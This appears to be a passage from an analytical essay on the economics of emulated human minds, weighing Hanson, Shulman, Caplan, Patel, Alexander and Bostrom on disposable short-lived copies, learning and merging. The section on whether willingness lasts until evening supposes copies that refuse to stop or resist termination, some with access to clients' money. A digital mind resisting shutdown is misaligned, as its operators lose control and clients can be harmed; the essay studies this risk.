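The argument also requires that other lineages cannot keep the willing one out. A licensing board that limits how many copies may practise law would cap the willing lineage's growth, though Shulman expected competition between jurisdictions to weaken such rules. As in the argument about wages, there must also be too many willing workers for them to form a cartel.

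The cartel condition causes some trouble for Shulman's argument. One advantage he claims for a superorganism is that its members could agree to limit their numbers, charge more than their running cost and spend the profit on further experiments, without needing patents or copyright. But while the superorganism is growing, it has to undercut its rivals and rent as many machines as it can. If it keeps its prices above cost before it has won, some less efficient rivals can afford to stay in business. The result might be a few large lineages with comfortable margins. Hanson's estimate that wages could reach four times hardware costs is consistent with such a market, in which a 10 per cent advantage would be useful but might not be decisive.

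### Why a mind might accept its own end

A mind could accept deletion because it doesn't regard deletion as death. Shulman quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is Relation R, "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause", rather than personal identity. Connectedness means direct psychological links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch or acting on an intention formed last week. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so a woman of 80 can be continuous with the girl she was at five, whom she barely remembers.

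This view gives a copy some comfort, but perhaps not enough. If the template was 40 years old, the copy that stops this evening shares all but one of its roughly 14,600 days with the copy that replaces it tomorrow. Nearly everything it cares about will continue, but no later mind will develop from its state this evening. It is linked to tomorrow's copy only through the snapshot from which both started. That link will satisfy someone who thinks similarity is enough, but not someone who wants a successor with today's memories.

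Hanson compared the loss to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much. He was originally describing a business risk, in which an upload makes a copy to try something that could pay very well but will probably fail. If it fails, the copy runs out of money and loses its brain and body. Many people would refuse the risk because they dislike the prospect of such a "death". Others would think they had lost only their experiences since the copy was made. Hanson expected evolution to favour the second group, since they would take profitable chances that the first group turned down.

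The comparison is accurate for the original, which goes on living and never learns what the copy did, but less accurate for the copy. A drunk guest can expect to wake up the next morning, even if with no memory of the evening, whereas the copy knows while it is still running that it will not wake up.

Even a mind that regards deletion as death might accept it out of loyalty. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by how much good they produce, might approve of replacing herself with a copy that will do more good. Self-interest could also lead to loyalty. Suppose a worker cares equally about two copies she is about to make. She will want each to care about the other as much as about itself, because a selfish copy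 might harm its sibling for a small gain. She therefore has a reason to encourage self-sacrifice in her successors, even if she is not inclined to it herself. Shulman and Hanson both thought that somebody might deliberately strengthen such attitudes by training the copies or altering their minds.

The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers give some idea of how common the underlying beliefs are. One question concerns Parfit's teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere out of new matter. Carroll (2009) reports in *Who Are You?* that, of 931 philosophers in the first survey, 337 (36 per cent) accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, 290 (31 per cent) thought the traveller dies, and 304 (33 per cent) gave some other answer. In 2020, 35 per cent of a broader group chose survival, 40 per cent chose death and 25 per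 cent answered otherwise.

These headline figures make the change look larger than it was, because the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the case well enough. When the organisers compared similar departments and counted answers the same way, survival stayed at 36 per cent and death rose from 31 to 34. In 2020 they also asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. Only 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent chose death, so many philosophers who would step into the teletransporter would apparently hesitate to be uploaded.

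The results are only loosely relevant to short-lived copies. The teletransporter leaves one successor, who remembers everything up to departure. A short-lived copy has spent a day diverging from its template, and nobody remembers that day after the copy stops. Shulman recognised this difference and wrote that the question covers a person's later selves but not "copy-siblings" made from the same ancestor. Carroll also pointed out that the question gave no details, so respondents had to imagine them. A philosopher can also believe that a procedure preserves what matters and still refuse to undergo it every day for an employer.

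Still, the forecast requires only a few willing people, and these surveys found hundreds of philosophers with a fairly broad view of what counts as survival. Early emulations might hold such views more often than the general public. If scanning destroys the brain, people who think uploading is death will mostly decline to be scanned, unless they are dying anyway or care more about leaving a digital successor than about surviving. Employers would therefore choose from a group that already included few of the most reluctant people.

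### Contracts in place of loyalty

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on his blog, Hanson disputed both that workers would need to share deep loyalties to a group for copying and deletion to happen and that such groups would grow to dominate whole civilisations. He did not dispute that copying and deletion would be profitable.

In Hanson's alternative, each emulated copy would agree, before anyone creates it, to start with certain resources and to die when it can no longer pay to live. He compared this to farmers, who owned their land and faced starvation if it didn't produce enough food. Property rights, contracts and trade let farming societies replace less productive farmers with more productive ones without requiring anybody to love the group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other lineages, and applying the same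 rules within a lineage would take little extra effort. Competition would still select for people who accept such deals peacefully, but Hanson thought this would take much less selection than producing devoted members of a superorganism.

This makes the forecast about short-lived copies easier to believe, since people already accept harsh contracts more often than they give their lives for a firm. But a farmer who works hard and has good weather can expect to live another year, while a copy made for one day's work will stop in the evening however well it does, unless it can earn enough to buy more time. Hanson's argument therefore applies more directly to workers who end because they fail than to workers who end on schedule. It also leaves open whether a template's promise binds its copy, even though the copy remembers making it.

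*Shulman On Superorgs* also argues that making minds share values involves tradeoffs. Loyalty is often strong in small groups such as teams and weaker in nations. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing human minds further in that direction would probably mean losing something else, such as mental agility. Agreement about goals also doesn't guarantee good coordination. Two inspectors with identical values could still search the same warehouse and leave the one next to it unchecked.

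Hanson's most practical objection to using brief copies to prevent value drift is that they have no chance to adapt to a particular job. Separate workers could each become expert in tax, patents or shipping, but there may be no easy way to combine their adaptations in one mind. The worker that is best on average could be much worse at tax law than a specialist. A superorganism could keep a separate template for each specialism, but the templates would have different experiences, so their values might drift apart too. Deleting copies before they drift is therefore most useful in jobs where trust matters more than improvement. These might include inspection and policing, which Shulman discusses, although police officers do get better with practice.

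Hanson conceded part of Shulman's case. He agreed that if the labour market resembled the software market, it would be efficient to train one mind highly and use copies of it for all the work in a range of tasks. These copies would find it somewhat easier than strangers to agree on goals. Shulman and Hanson both expect large groups of identical workers, many of them short-lived, and disagree mainly about how large and unified the groups would become.

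### Docility and fear

In his Econlib review, Caplan argued that Hanson had underestimated the effect of selection, because Hanson reasoned from typical human behaviour while expecting employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. If they did, he thought, roughly the opposite of most of the book's details would happen. He also thought emulations would be so docile that they would pose no serious threat to humanity.

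Docile templates would make it easier to find workers willing to be discarded, but employers would have less reason to discard extreme workaholics. Suppose a worker sleeps for eight hours, takes one hour off and works for the other fifteen. Keeping that worker on takes 1.6 hours of running time per hour of work. Ten copies that each worked fifteen hours from one rested snapshot would need 1.06. The kept worker would need about 1.5 times as much running time, compared with 1.8 times in the earlier example of a 12-hour day. An employer might prefer to keep such a devoted worker, along with its memories.

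Caplan's argument is strongest for routine work. Employers would select for profit, and docility is profitable only if it doesn't undermine other useful traits. A claims handler who never questions instructions could be ideal, but a contract lawyer with the same habit might let a client sign something disastrous. Since one template could supply a whole trade, employers could afford to search widely for someone both brilliant and obedient, but nobody knows how many such people exist.

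Caplan also asked whether employers would need willing workers at all. In a later exchange on Econlib, Hanson argued that threats of pain motivate people only in the most routine and physical jobs, and that emulations were best compared to a few hundred of the world's most productive people, who aren't motivated by fear. Caplan replied that the research Hanson relied on concerned workers who were free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of execution, couldn't flee, and produced a bomb quickly. He added that slave-owners often didn't know how much a person could do, so a harsh quota meant punishing many people who were already doing their best. An owner of copies would have much better information, because most emulations would descend from a few well-known people.

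The bomb is one example, and the scientists may also have worked from patriotism or an interest in physics. In any case, fear of death would be a poor way to motivate a short-lived copy. If a copy will end this evening anyway, an employer who threatens to end it this afternoon can take away only a few hours. The employer could threaten pain, or promise to let the best copy of the day continue. Otherwise the copy has to care about something that will outlast it, such as its template's income, its siblings or the work itself. This is a good reason to expect selection for loyalty even in a market where employers could stop copies without asking them.

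### Whether willingness would last until evening

A template that agrees to make short-lived copies knows that it will still exist tomorrow. Its own experience would also mislead it. After making one copy a day for 1,000 days, it would remember agreeing 1,000 times and surviving each time, but it would have no memory of any copy being ended. It might become steadily more relaxed about the arrangement even if every copy had been terrified at the end.

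If the template makes ten copies each morning, 11 minds remember agreeing, and ten of them will stop that evening. Someone who agrees while picturing herself as the one who goes home has not accepted the deal that the other ten will get. A careful employer would ask again after copying, when each mind knows which one it is.

The employer could also run the whole day as a test. If copies from a snapshot complete 30,000 trial days and none of them resists, the employer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of resistance under those conditions is below one in 10,000. At $2 an hour and 12 hours per trial, this would cost $720,000, a small sum for a template that will supply millions of copies. But 30,000 versions of an ordinary day are weak evidence of how copies would behave on an unusual one. A copy might discover during its shift that its employer is cheating a client, or have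 an idea it badly wants to finish. Even at a resistance rate of one in 10,000, an employer running a million copies a day could face 100 that refused to stop, and some of them might have access to clients' money.

No experiment can yet show how copies would behave in their last hour. Competition would act on their behaviour and not directly on their feelings. A copy that dreads being discarded but finishes its work and doesn't resist costs its employer no more than one that accepts it. Markets would select for real acceptance only to the extent that frightened copies work badly, try to escape or make their templates unwilling to supply more copies.

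## The case that experience is too valuable to discard

If a copied lawyer spends the afternoon working out how to handle an unusual lease and then stops, a copy started from the same snapshot tomorrow will have to work it out again. Hanson concedes that spurs "forego chances to learn from tasks". Whether the loss outweighs the saving on upkeep depends on how much a worker learns in a day and how many later workers benefit from it.

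Hanson's own scenario relies heavily on experience. He expects most emulations to be near the age of peak productivity, which he puts at a subjective age of 50 or more. The first emulations would already have that experience, because he expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers. He expects later scans to be of young people, who learn better, and their emulations would have to gain experience at work. He also told MIT IDE that emulations that go on running have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. So some copies have to run for subjective decades, even if most last a few hours.

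### How much a worker learns in a day

Economists call improvement through practice "learning by doing", a phrase from a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, explains that growth models of the time treated technological progress as something that simply happened as the years passed. Arrow wanted a cause for it, and one of his clues came from aircraft factories. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright had found that the labour needed to build each airframe fell in a regular way:

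hours for the Nth airframe = b · N^(−1/3)

Here b is the number of hours the first airframe takes. If b is 1,000, the eighth takes 500 hours, the 64th takes 250 and the thousandth takes 100. Every doubling of experience cuts the time by about a fifth. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reports the same slope for fighters, bombers and transport planes. He adds that costs fall faster in operations where people set the pace than in those where machines do, which suggests that people do much of the learning.

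Suppose a lawyer's work on leases follows Wright's curve. After d days of practice, one more day cuts the time she needs per lease by a fraction of about 1/(3d). That is roughly 3 per cent after ten days, 0.1 per cent after 333 days and 0.01 per cent after 3,333 days. An employer therefore loses far more by discarding a day of a beginner's experience than a day of a veteran's.

Steelworks have improved more slowly, as this would predict for mature operations. The Horndal works in central Sweden went 15 years from the mid-1930s with no new investment beyond minor repairs and replacements, yet output per worker rose by about 2 per cent a year, according to Chicago Booth. That is about a third in total, or less than 0.01 per cent per working day. In *Tweaking and the Horndal effect*, Spiegel and Hendel studied a modern steel mill that made an unchanged product with fixed capital and doubled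 its production in almost 12 years. Investment and an incentive plan explained part of the increase, and they attributed the large remainder to workers continually experimenting with small changes.

These figures are for factories, where some of what workers learn ends up in the tools and instructions. If a steelworker finds that a furnace runs better at a different setting, the firm can write the setting down and keep using it after that worker leaves. Short-lived copies could improve a steel mill in the same way, as long as each had time to experiment and report its findings. The case for keeping a digital worker therefore depends on knowledge that it can't write down or that a successor would take too long to read.

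Arrow also concluded from psychological research that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. This weakens the case for keeping workers who do routine jobs, since a handler learns almost nothing from the thousandth insurance claim. But it makes discarding look much worse in jobs full of surprises. If a copy of Alexander's surgeon handles a rare complication badly in March and is then discarded, the copy on duty when the complication recurs in October will be just as unprepared.

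### Skills that a snapshot already holds

An employer who discards a copy loses only what the copy learned after the snapshot, which is mostly knowledge of a particular firm and its business. The economist Gary Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific training helps to show how valuable this knowledge might be.

In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) divided training into two kinds. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms, as when a machinist learns his trade in the army and then works for an aircraft company. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Becker's examples include teaching a new employee how the organisation works. He treated the cost of finding and testing new staff like specific training, because the firm also loses that investment when they leave.

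Who pays depends on who can collect the return. A firm that paid for general training would lose its money when a rival hired the worker at the market wage, so in a competitive market trainees pay, by accepting lower wages while they learn. If a trainee could produce $20 an hour and the training costs $5 an hour, the wage is $15. For specific training, Becker's formula is:

trainee's wage = productivity − (1 − a) · C

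C is the cost of training and a is the firm's share of the return. If the firm collects 60 per cent of the return, it also pays 60 per cent of the cost, and the trainee's wage is $18. The firm and the worker share the cost and the return because either could lose if the worker left. The worker can't sell specific skills elsewhere, and the firm would have to pay for training again to get an equally profitable replacement. Becker quotes Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk whose departure might cost his firm several times his salary, although he probably couldn't get half that salary anywhere else.

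An employer that owns a trained digital worker's snapshot can't lose those skills to a rival unless someone steals or copies the snapshot, so it can safely pay for general training as well as specific training. Even with human workers, Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002) show in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* that the chance to give specific training leads employers to invest in general training too. Discarding copies each evening wastes little general skill, because every later copy of the trained snapshot starts with it.

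Specific knowledge is useful to fewer copies. What a copy learns about a client on Tuesday is useful on Wednesday only to copies that serve the same client, and it goes out of date when the client changes its plans. Marshall's clerk had this kind of knowledge, and an employer who ends every copy each evening loses it as if the clerk left every day.

In Hanson's forecast, experience could still command a price. In a passage from *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he argues that copying makes the most skilled emulations as plentiful as any others, so wages hardly reward general differences in ability. Wages still vary to cover the cost of training for particular tasks. Talent would be cheap because employers could copy it, but a day's training would still take a day of running time.

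### When keeping a copy pays

Suppose a copy has finished its shift and its employer must decide whether to end it or to let it rest and start tomorrow's copies from it. Keeping it pays when:

g · h · n > u

Here g is the productivity gain from the copy's experience, h is the number of future working hours for which each successor benefits, n is the number of successors that inherit the experience, and u is the copy's upkeep in hours. If a day's experience makes each successor 0.1 per cent more productive for the next 1,000 hours, that experience is worth one hour of work per successor. If keeping the copy takes 12 hours of sleep and leisure, the employer breaks even with 12 successors and gains with any more.

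A "successor" in this sense need not be one long-lived worker, because only the total hours worked by minds that inherit the lesson matter. Twelve kept workers with 1,000 hours each are equivalent to 1,000 day-long copies with 12 hours each, since both groups do 12,000 hours of work. A clinic with one operating theatre, open around the clock, would need 500 days to get that much work from its surgeons, so it would be right to discard the day's experience if it expected the lesson to be out of date within a year. At Horndal's rate of improvement, the lesson would be worth about a twelfth as much, and the employer in the first example would need about 150 successors.

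By contrast, a firm with 1,000 lawyers on the same kind of work recovers the whole upkeep of one kept copy in a day. Tomorrow's copies will work 12,000 hours, so a gain of 0.1 per cent is worth 12 hours. But the firm has no reason to keep a second copy that has learned much the same things, because each of tomorrow's lawyers can start from only one copy. It therefore keeps one and ends the other 999. It can also look for the copy that learned the most that day, although judging that takes time.

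Learning therefore reduces how often an employer discards every copy much more than it reduces the share of copies the employer discards. Suppose a project needs N workers at a time, each working 12 hours a day, and lasts D days. One worker stays on and learns, while the others start each morning from its latest snapshot. Under Wright's curve, after d days, another day of learning saves a fraction 1/(3d) of the remaining 12 · N · (D − d) hours and requires 12 hours of upkeep. The employer should keep the learner running while N · (D − d) is greater than 3d, which is the first N/(N + 3) of the project. After that, the employer can stop updating the snapshot and end every copy at the end of its shift.

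| Workers needed at a time | Share of the project for which keeping one copy pays | Share of each day's copies that end while one is learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 77% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

A large employer would thus keep one copy learning for almost the whole project and still discard nearly all the others. A lone worker should learn for the first quarter of the project and then start each remaining day from the same snapshot. That advice is plausible for a proofreader but absurd for a lawyer at a 100-day trial, who would arrive on the last day with no memory of events since day 25. The calculation includes only improvement at the task and assumes that nothing important happens after the employer takes the snapshot. Where recent events matter, the employer also has to pay to brief each new copy, and if a briefing can't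 convey enough, the employer has to keep the same worker.

The loss is larger when tasks differ. Suppose the firm's 1,000 lawyers each serve a different client and learn almost only about that client. Each lawyer then belongs in the first row of the table, not the last. To preserve what they learn, the firm would have to run all 1,000 through the night, which takes 12,000 hours of upkeep instead of 12. If it keeps only one, it loses 999 days of experience that nobody else has. This is the main weakness in Hanson's forecast as far as learning is concerned, and it is most serious in professional work, where jobs differ and clients expect people to remember them.

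### Merging what copies learn

The firm would not face this choice if it could put the lessons of all 1,000 lawyers into one mind. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies that do this, in which AI does every job, including management. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was only 25 per cent confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. The AIs he has in mind are descendants of today's language models that can do almost anything a person can, and he explicitly excludes emulations.

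Patel's firm centres on "mega-Sundar", an AI named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It constantly starts specialised copies of itself to deal with customers, write software and run data centres, and it reabsorbs what they learn. Patel suggests three ways to do this. The copies could write summaries, or they could pass on the internal numerical representations a model works with, without translating them into words. Engineers could also add a particular insight by editing the central model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. He compares this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers, but thinks a central AI could absorb knowledge much more efficiently.

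With merging, an employer pays to absorb a copy's lessons instead of paying to keep the copy. If absorbing them took six minutes of running time instead of 12 hours, and a day's experience was worth one hour to each successor, merging would return ten times its cost with a single successor. The gains could also be much larger. A template with 333 days of practice improves by 0.1 per cent when its employer keeps one more day. If the employer could merge a full day from each of 1,000 copies, the template would have 1,333 days of practice, and on Wright's curve it would need 37 per cent less time for each task. This is an upper limit, because copies that start from one snapshot and do similar work will learn many of the same things, and on Arrow's view the repeated lessons add little.

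So if merging works, the argument from experience becomes an argument for short-lived copies. The employer could preserve what a worker knows without keeping it running, and could end the copy as soon as it had passed on its lessons. Patel himself seems to see it this way. He compares the workers to Mr. Meeseeks, a cartoon creature that is summoned for one task and vanishes when it is done, and asks why a firm would pay outsiders when it could make such workers for anything it needed.

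Experience would then belong to the firm rather than to individual workers. Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable as labour becomes easy to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or copy someone equally skilled, but would still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving used to train it. In Becker's terms, general skill would be cheap everywhere and firms would compete on firm-specific knowledge. Such a firm could discard copies freely as long as it carefully preserved what they had learned.

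Patel's claims about the quality of merging are his least convincing. He writes that the firm would preserve every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies and have almost no miscommunication, but he supports this mainly with comparisons to existing techniques. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. This shows that two models can divide a task, but not that one can acquire another's judgment about a difficult client. In a footnote, Patel considers whether models should communicate through a limited set of symbols after all, because compressing information forces them to find the insight in it. If so, a good written report might be more valuable than a complete transfer of memory.

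Merging would be harder still for emulations if, as Hanson assumes, engineers can make only limited tweaks to them. He thinks two emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. But that would convey only the other mind's current thoughts, not the changes that a year's practice had made to its neural connections.

Emulations could still pass on some of their experience through written reports. Suppose each of 1,000 copies writes a report that takes five minutes to read. One kept worker would need 83 hours to read them all and the same again for upkeep, or 167 hours in total. At 20 times human speed it would finish in a little over eight hours, in time for the next day's copies to start from its snapshot. Those 167 hours are about 1.4 per cent of the 12,000 hours the new copies will work, so the method is worthwhile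 on the first day if the reports raise output by more than that. It should work well for facts, such as which landlords dispute their repair bills, but it would work badly for a surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on a stitch, because reading about a skill isn't enough to acquire it.

### What experience costs

Hanson argues that experience also does harm, because brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments. Within a few subjective centuries, he thinks, an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and must retire. If he is right, an employer that keeps a copy for its memories also keeps habits that will eventually hinder the copy's work.

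Hanson's blog post *Why Does Software Rot?* offers the general hypothesis that systems which adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this tendency in human and animal brains, software, product design, species and individual cells. The post answers the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who had restated Hanson's idea as a "law of computing" that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, must decline over time (Lemire, 2015). Lemire thought this law was false, and argued that programs such as Apache and Linux had become far more flexible with age. Programmers had modified Apache, which runs much of the web, so heavily that its name is a pun on "a patchy server". Linus Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux for one type of personal computer, and modified versions now run on phones and much of the internet.

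Hanson replied by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest of the system, and architecture is everything else. The more content a system has fitted to its architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. He thinks Lemire's examples lasted and grew large because their basic architecture suited a problem that stayed stable. When a new problem needs a different architecture, programmers often have to start again, and Hanson thinks this happens too often for youthful impatience to explain it.

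This is a reasonable answer about software, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to test. Unless someone can identify a suitable architecture beforehand, almost any history will fit, because the architecture can be judged afterward by how well the program aged. It is also unclear which parts of a mind are architecture and which are content. A lawyer's knowledge of 500 clients looks like content, and learning about another client probably doesn't make her any more rigid. Her habit of treating every dispute as a negotiation looks more like architecture. If so, the firm-specific facts that employers most want to keep might also do the least harm.

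The direct evidence about people is suggestive. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* describes how cardiologists responded when US regulators warned of dangerous complications from drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open. More experienced cardiologists were more likely to keep using the stents, and colleagues at every level of experience tended to follow them. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports a similar pattern in research, and suggests that older scientists may also influence which work their collaborators and the authors they review cite.

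Neither study can separate experience from the other things that change with age. Older doctors and scientists have older bodies, reputations to protect and fewer years to benefit from retraining. An emulation's hardware need not age, so only the part of the decline caused by experience itself would carry over. Nobody has observed a human mind with 80 years of memories in a healthy 25-year-old brain, which is roughly what a long-serving emulation would be.

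Lemire (2015) came closer to Hanson in a later post, accepting that people become less open to new experience as they learn more, regardless of biology. One reason he gave was economic. Someone who has programmed in Java for five years has an enormous advantage over beginners in Java and every incentive to ignore newer languages. Skills and experience also often transfer poorly. An employer of copies could deal with these causes much more easily. It could keep the veteran working in Java and train a copy in the new language, starting from a snapshot taken before those five years. It would pay for the second training once and have both specialists.

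Employers of digital workers can keep old snapshots as a safeguard against rigidity, which employers of humans can't do, but copying also makes rigidity more dangerous. A hospital with 50 experienced cardiologists will have at least a few who take a safety warning seriously. If all 50 are copies of one veteran, they may all dismiss it. To avoid this, an employer would have to keep several lines of workers with different histories, even when one line was clearly the best on ordinary days.

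Hanson's timescale limits how much the prospect of decline supports the case for short-lived copies. If a mind takes a century, or about 36,500 days, to become uncompetitive, one more day of memories makes it only very slightly more rigid. That is a reason to retire a worker after a long career, not after a single day. Merging could change this if inflexibility comes from the amount of experience rather than the passage of time. A mind that absorbed a day of experience from each of 1,000 copies each day would take in a century's worth in 37 days. Its employer might then want to merge only the few lessons that successors were likely to need, and discard the rest with the copies that learned them.

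## The case that redesigned minds would remove the reason for disposable copies

The firm with 1,000 emulated lawyers serving different clients has to choose between paying for their rest and losing their experience. It faces this choice only because the lawyers get tired. If engineers could alter them so that they never needed rest, the firm could keep all 1,000, pausing each one when there was no work for it and restarting it later with its memories intact. Ending a lawyer would then save the firm only the cost of storage.

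Even a partial reduction in workers' need for rest would make short-lived copies less attractive. When ten day-long copies share one rested snapshot, each saves its employer nine-tenths of the rest a worker needs per day. That is 10.8 hours of running time if a worker sleeps and relaxes for 12 hours a day, but only 54 minutes if redesign has cut the 12 hours to one. Briefing each new copy for an hour would then take more time than the copy saves.

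### Stimulants and reward centres

In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander argues that employers would start altering emulations almost immediately. Hanson suggests that emulations might suppress their sexuality to save time and attention. Alexander, a psychiatrist, answers that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this to people. A simulated drug could be much stronger, because it would have no body to harm and could act on one small region of the brain. Researchers could also test it on thousands of copies of the same person and use a saved state to replace any that died.

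Two alterations worry Alexander most. One is a permanent simulated stimulant that would keep workers' minds on the task. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an emulation that drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy at work. With simulated stimulants, he says, the employer would increase the worker's dose instead of terminating the worker. The other alteration is control of the brain's reward centres, which would let an employer make the assigned task the only thing a worker ever wanted to think about. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery.

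These alterations would deal with boredom and the wish for leisure, but it is less clear that they would remove the need for sleep. A stimulant can keep a tired person alert for a night, but sleep also helps people retain what they have learned. An employer who keeps a worker for its experience needs that worker to retain what it learns.

Alexander's answer to the problem of side effects would also involve disposable copies. He thinks side effects would hardly matter because an employer could reload a damaged mind from a backup, which means ending the damaged copy and starting another. Suppose a stimulant raises output by a fifth and causes lasting damage after a day. An employer couldn't give it to a kept worker for long, but could give it to a fresh copy every morning and erase that copy every night. Harmful alterations would therefore give employers a new reason to discard copies, though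 safe ones would favour kept workers.

Alexander expects the changes to go much further. Drawing on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a program, and each change raises profits. Later, banks run by algorithms replace the human shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy still grows, but nobody in it wants anything from the growth. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and sees almost no interesting difference between it and a world of fully drugged emulations.

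Alexander thinks ordinary humans could still live comfortably in enclaves on income from their investments, at least for a while. His bleakest conclusion is about the workers, and it depends on the claim that each step away from a normal human mind makes a worker more productive.

### Specialised parts in place of whole people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, that competition could favour specialised modules over whole persons. An emulated lawyer, for example, does arithmetic, searches for precedents, drafts clauses and reassures clients. Buying arithmetic from a program that does only that might be cheaper for a firm than running the parts of every lawyer's brain that handle numbers. If the firm could do the same for searching and drafting, it might eventually not need the lawyer.

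The possible saving is much larger than the saving on rest. If a task needed only a tenth of the lawyer's brain, and that tenth could run alone, an hour of work would cost 20 cents instead of the $2.20 that a day-long copy costs. But nobody knows whether a tenth of a brain could do anything useful alone.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, he thinks it would often be convenient to copy an emulation and later turn the copy off, which would in a sense kill a person. He gives other reasons why very short lives might suit some applications. He suggests that in the longer run, artificial minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they become less distinct as individuals.

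Redesigned minds might also stop being conscious. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from the book, argues that competition could lead to machine intelligence less and less like a brain. Engineers might build it from scratch, or emulations might modify themselves until little of their human form was left. Pleasure and pain could also disappear if another system of motivation worked better. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. They are compatible with Hanson's forecast if disposable copies of whole people come first and less human workers replace them later.

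A module would probably be even more disposable than a copied lawyer. One that calculates a tax bill doesn't need to remember the previous client, so every run can start from the same state and end once it produces the answer. Most people wouldn't mourn it. Cases between a simple module and a full copy are harder, because a fragment with enough of the lawyer's mind to reassure a frightened client might also be able to feel fear.

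### How many minds would begin and end

Redesign could therefore lead to a tireless kept worker or to a disposable fragment that is less than a person. If redesign fails or never happens, disposable whole minds remain the cheaper choice for many jobs. These outcomes differ enormously in how many minds they create and end. The table compares them for a firm that needs 12,000 hours of legal work a day, assuming that kept workers run at human speed and have century-long careers, and that an hour of work takes 50 separate runs of a module.

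| Who or what does the work | Started and ended in an average year |
|---|---|
| Tireless kept workers, 24 hours a day | 5 |
| Ordinary kept workers, 12 hours a day | 10 |
| Whole copies that last 12 hours | 365,000 |
| Whole copies that last one hour | 4.4 million |
| Modules | 219 million runs, perhaps no persons |

The number of minds running at any moment would change much less than the number that end each year. If hardware is scarce, employers will keep every machine busy whichever kind of worker they use. A firm that replaced day-long copies with tireless workers would have about as many minds running as before, but only five would end in a year instead of 365,000.

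Discarding fewer copies wouldn't necessarily give them better lives. Bostrom imagines a worker running in pain on a steep treadmill, with more than 49 years to go until its next break, when it will die. He thinks some way out, even oblivion, would be desirable if life became permanently worse than not existing. It might be more merciful to discard a worker like this after one day.

Bostrom leaves open whether workers would suffer. Their owners could adjust their mood directly, so the workers would feel whatever made them most productive. He suggests that this could be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy might be close to paradise, or a sullen or anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He thinks the fact that most people today are fairly happy is weak evidence about emulations, because cheerfulness may have evolved partly to impress other members of the group. An employer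 who can inspect a worker's output has less reason to care whether it seems cheerful.

### Why Hanson expects only small changes

Hanson assumes that engineers can make only limited tweaks to emulated minds, which leaves little room for changes as large as these. He thinks emulations might lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting, but are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects the longest-lasting features to include those that support social life and those that humans share with most mammals.

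Sleep is a feature that mammals share. If tweaks removed the desire for leisure but not the need for eight hours of sleep a day, a kept worker would need 1.5 hours of running time for each hour of work. Ten copies sharing one night's sleep would need 1.05 hours. Short-lived copies would therefore still use 30 per cent less running time, compared with 45 per cent less when workers also need leisure. On this reading of Hanson's premise, Alexander's stimulants would weaken the case for short-lived copies but not remove it.

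Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, defended the premise by comparing the brain to old software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which is very hard to follow. Hanson asked readers to imagine having only the object code of dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago. Using it to work out a general program that could do the same jobs would be very hard, and he thinks working out the general design of a mind from a collection of scanned brains would be just as hard.

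Rafal Smigrodzki, debating Hanson on a mailing list, objected that brains differ only slightly from one another and that whole sciences already describe them. He also argued that a brain builds most of its detailed structure by applying a few principles to experience, so engineers would need to learn only those principles. He cited devices that move a limb using a few hundred electrodes, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord, as evidence that brains divide into working parts. He thought an emulation could keep its important memories and delete the accumulated clutter, which would also help a retained worker avoid becoming rigid with age.

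Hanson replied that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than ordinary software, or whether a few principles would be enough without much other detail. The electrode example didn't persuade him, and he seems right about that, because moving a limb is a much simpler problem than separating a lawyer's judgment from the rest of her mind.

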